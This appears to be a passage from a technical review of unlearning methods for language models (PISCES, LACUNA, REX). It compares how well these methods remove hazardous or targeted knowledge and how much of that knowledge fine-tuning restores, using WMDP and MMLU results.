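| PISCES | 14.3 / 7.7 | 84.1 / 87.6 | 97.2 / 99.4 | 51.5 / 65.4 |

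PISCES scores best in every column shown, but some gaps are tiny. On Llama, it beats RMU by less than a point on similar topics and on MMLU. Its gain in precision is clearer on Gemma, especially over ELM, which kept only 53.9% of the score on similar topics.

The gain in durability is the stronger result. After relearning, the Llama model edited with PISCES reached 65.4% of its original score, compared with at least 93.2% for the other methods. MEMIT nearly matched PISCES on Gemma, but it had also cut the model's MMLU score by almost half.

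Even so, fine-tuning on text that did not contain the answers restored about 63% of the accuracy that PISCES had removed from the Llama model. One likely reason is that the model uses a single feature for many facts about a concept, so training on some of those facts restores the feature for the others too, as in the earlier example with capitals.

The method also depends on the autoencoder having learned a suitable feature. Across the eleven concepts, remaining accuracy tended to be lower when the features matched the concept better (correlation −0.72). PISCES worked best on concepts with clear features, such as golf and baseball, and did worse on uranium.

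### Understanding French without producing it

PISCES edits weights, but it chooses features by the words they promote, so it could be blocking the production of an answer more than removing the underlying knowledge. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* reports that suppressing a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French, but the model still understood French, and its general reasoning, measured by MMLU, stayed intact. The paper concludes that such interventions bias a model's output without changing its knowledge.

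In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), changing one feature at one layer of a Gemma model switched the language of its output with up to 90% success while preserving the meaning. Such a feature appears to control which language the model writes in, and suppressing it leaves the rest of the model's knowledge of that language in place.

If an edit removes a stored fact, the model should do worse on every task that needs the fact. If the edit only stops the model from stating the fact, the model can still recognise it in a text, pick it from a list or use it to reach another answer. A model that can no longer write "Hogwarts" might still answer correctly when asked which country Harry Potter's school is in. A permanent edit could be either kind, because a developer can also build a block on output into the weights.

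Language may be an unusually easy case because a bilingual model has to separate meaning from the language of its output, so the French result doesn't prove that PISCES is equally shallow. Open-ended questions about an erased concept can't rule that out either, because they mostly require the model to write the concept's own words. Questions whose answers lie outside the concept would be a better test.

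### Models in which the location is known

All of these methods rely on a guess about where the knowledge is stored. Checking one localisation method against another would show only whether they agree, not whether either is right. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by choosing in advance where a model will store certain facts.

Researchers continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided these people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network. A training example about someone in a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all weights. Three of the groups were to be forgotten and the other three retained.

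Existing unlearning methods did well when judged by the models' outputs, but they were very imprecise about which weights they changed, and attacks recovered the details. When Boglioni and colleagues gave a simple gradient method the true location of the details, it erased them well and withstood the same attacks. This is the best answer so far to Hase and colleagues' objection, because it suggests that knowing the location can help a great deal and that the weak point may be the methods for finding it.

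But the experiment also made the task easier than it would be in an ordinary model, because it stored the details to forget and the details to retain in separate weights. Normal pretraining lets the same weights store both, so even a perfect localisation method might find no set of weights that a developer could safely erase.

### Moving hazardous knowledge into removable experts

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues propose a method intended to create that separation in a finished mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, each layer has 256 experts, and the router selects eight for each token.

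The REX method adds eight new experts to every layer. These start as copies of the experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for general text. Each expert's score is the difference between the two rates, so an expert that handles 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general ones scores 2 points, while one that handles 12% and 2% scores 10. Subtracting the general rate avoids copying experts that are used heavily for all text. REX also scales down the experts it copied, to weaken the hazardous knowledge in them.

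Training then separates the two kinds of knowledge by updating only the new experts on hazardous text and only the original experts on general text. The new experts are unavailable on general text, so the model must process it using only the original ones. Two further losses train the router to send hazardous tokens, but not general ones, to the new experts. The developer can then delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to the remaining model. Authorised researchers can receive the full model, including the new experts.

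The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions in percent. Fine-tuning used 250 million tokens of instruction data without the life-science parts.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU alone | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
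| Deleted and RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuned with the experts attached, then deleted | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

The new experts hold some of the knowledge. In Intern-S2, deleting them before the RMU step lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts lowered it only to 78.9%. But most of the knowledge remained after deletion alone, with the three models keeping between 65% and 84% of their margin above guessing. The RMU step caused the rest of the drop in accuracy.

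Jin and colleagues emphasise a larger figure for Qwen, whose accuracy rose by 48.4 points, from 32.4% to 80.8%, when the experts were reattached to the cleaned model. They conclude that the experts store the knowledge. Some of the rise may instead occur because the reattached experts take over most of the processing of hazardous tokens, leaving less to the experts that RMU had trained to disrupt such text.

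Removal also lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in MMLU, so the deletion removes some harmless related knowledge too.

REX held up best when the developer fine-tuned the full model first and then deleted the experts before release. During fine-tuning, the router sends related tokens to the new experts, so deleting them also removes what they relearned. This helps a company that still has its own training to do, but someone who downloads the released model doesn't have the experts. Their situation is closer to the test in which Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the model after deletion. Biology accuracy then climbed back to between 55.7% and 64.6%, although the training data contained no life science. Cybersecurity accuracy rose from between 26% and 29% to about 36% in all three models, while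 the original models scored between 51% and 59% after the same fine-tuning.
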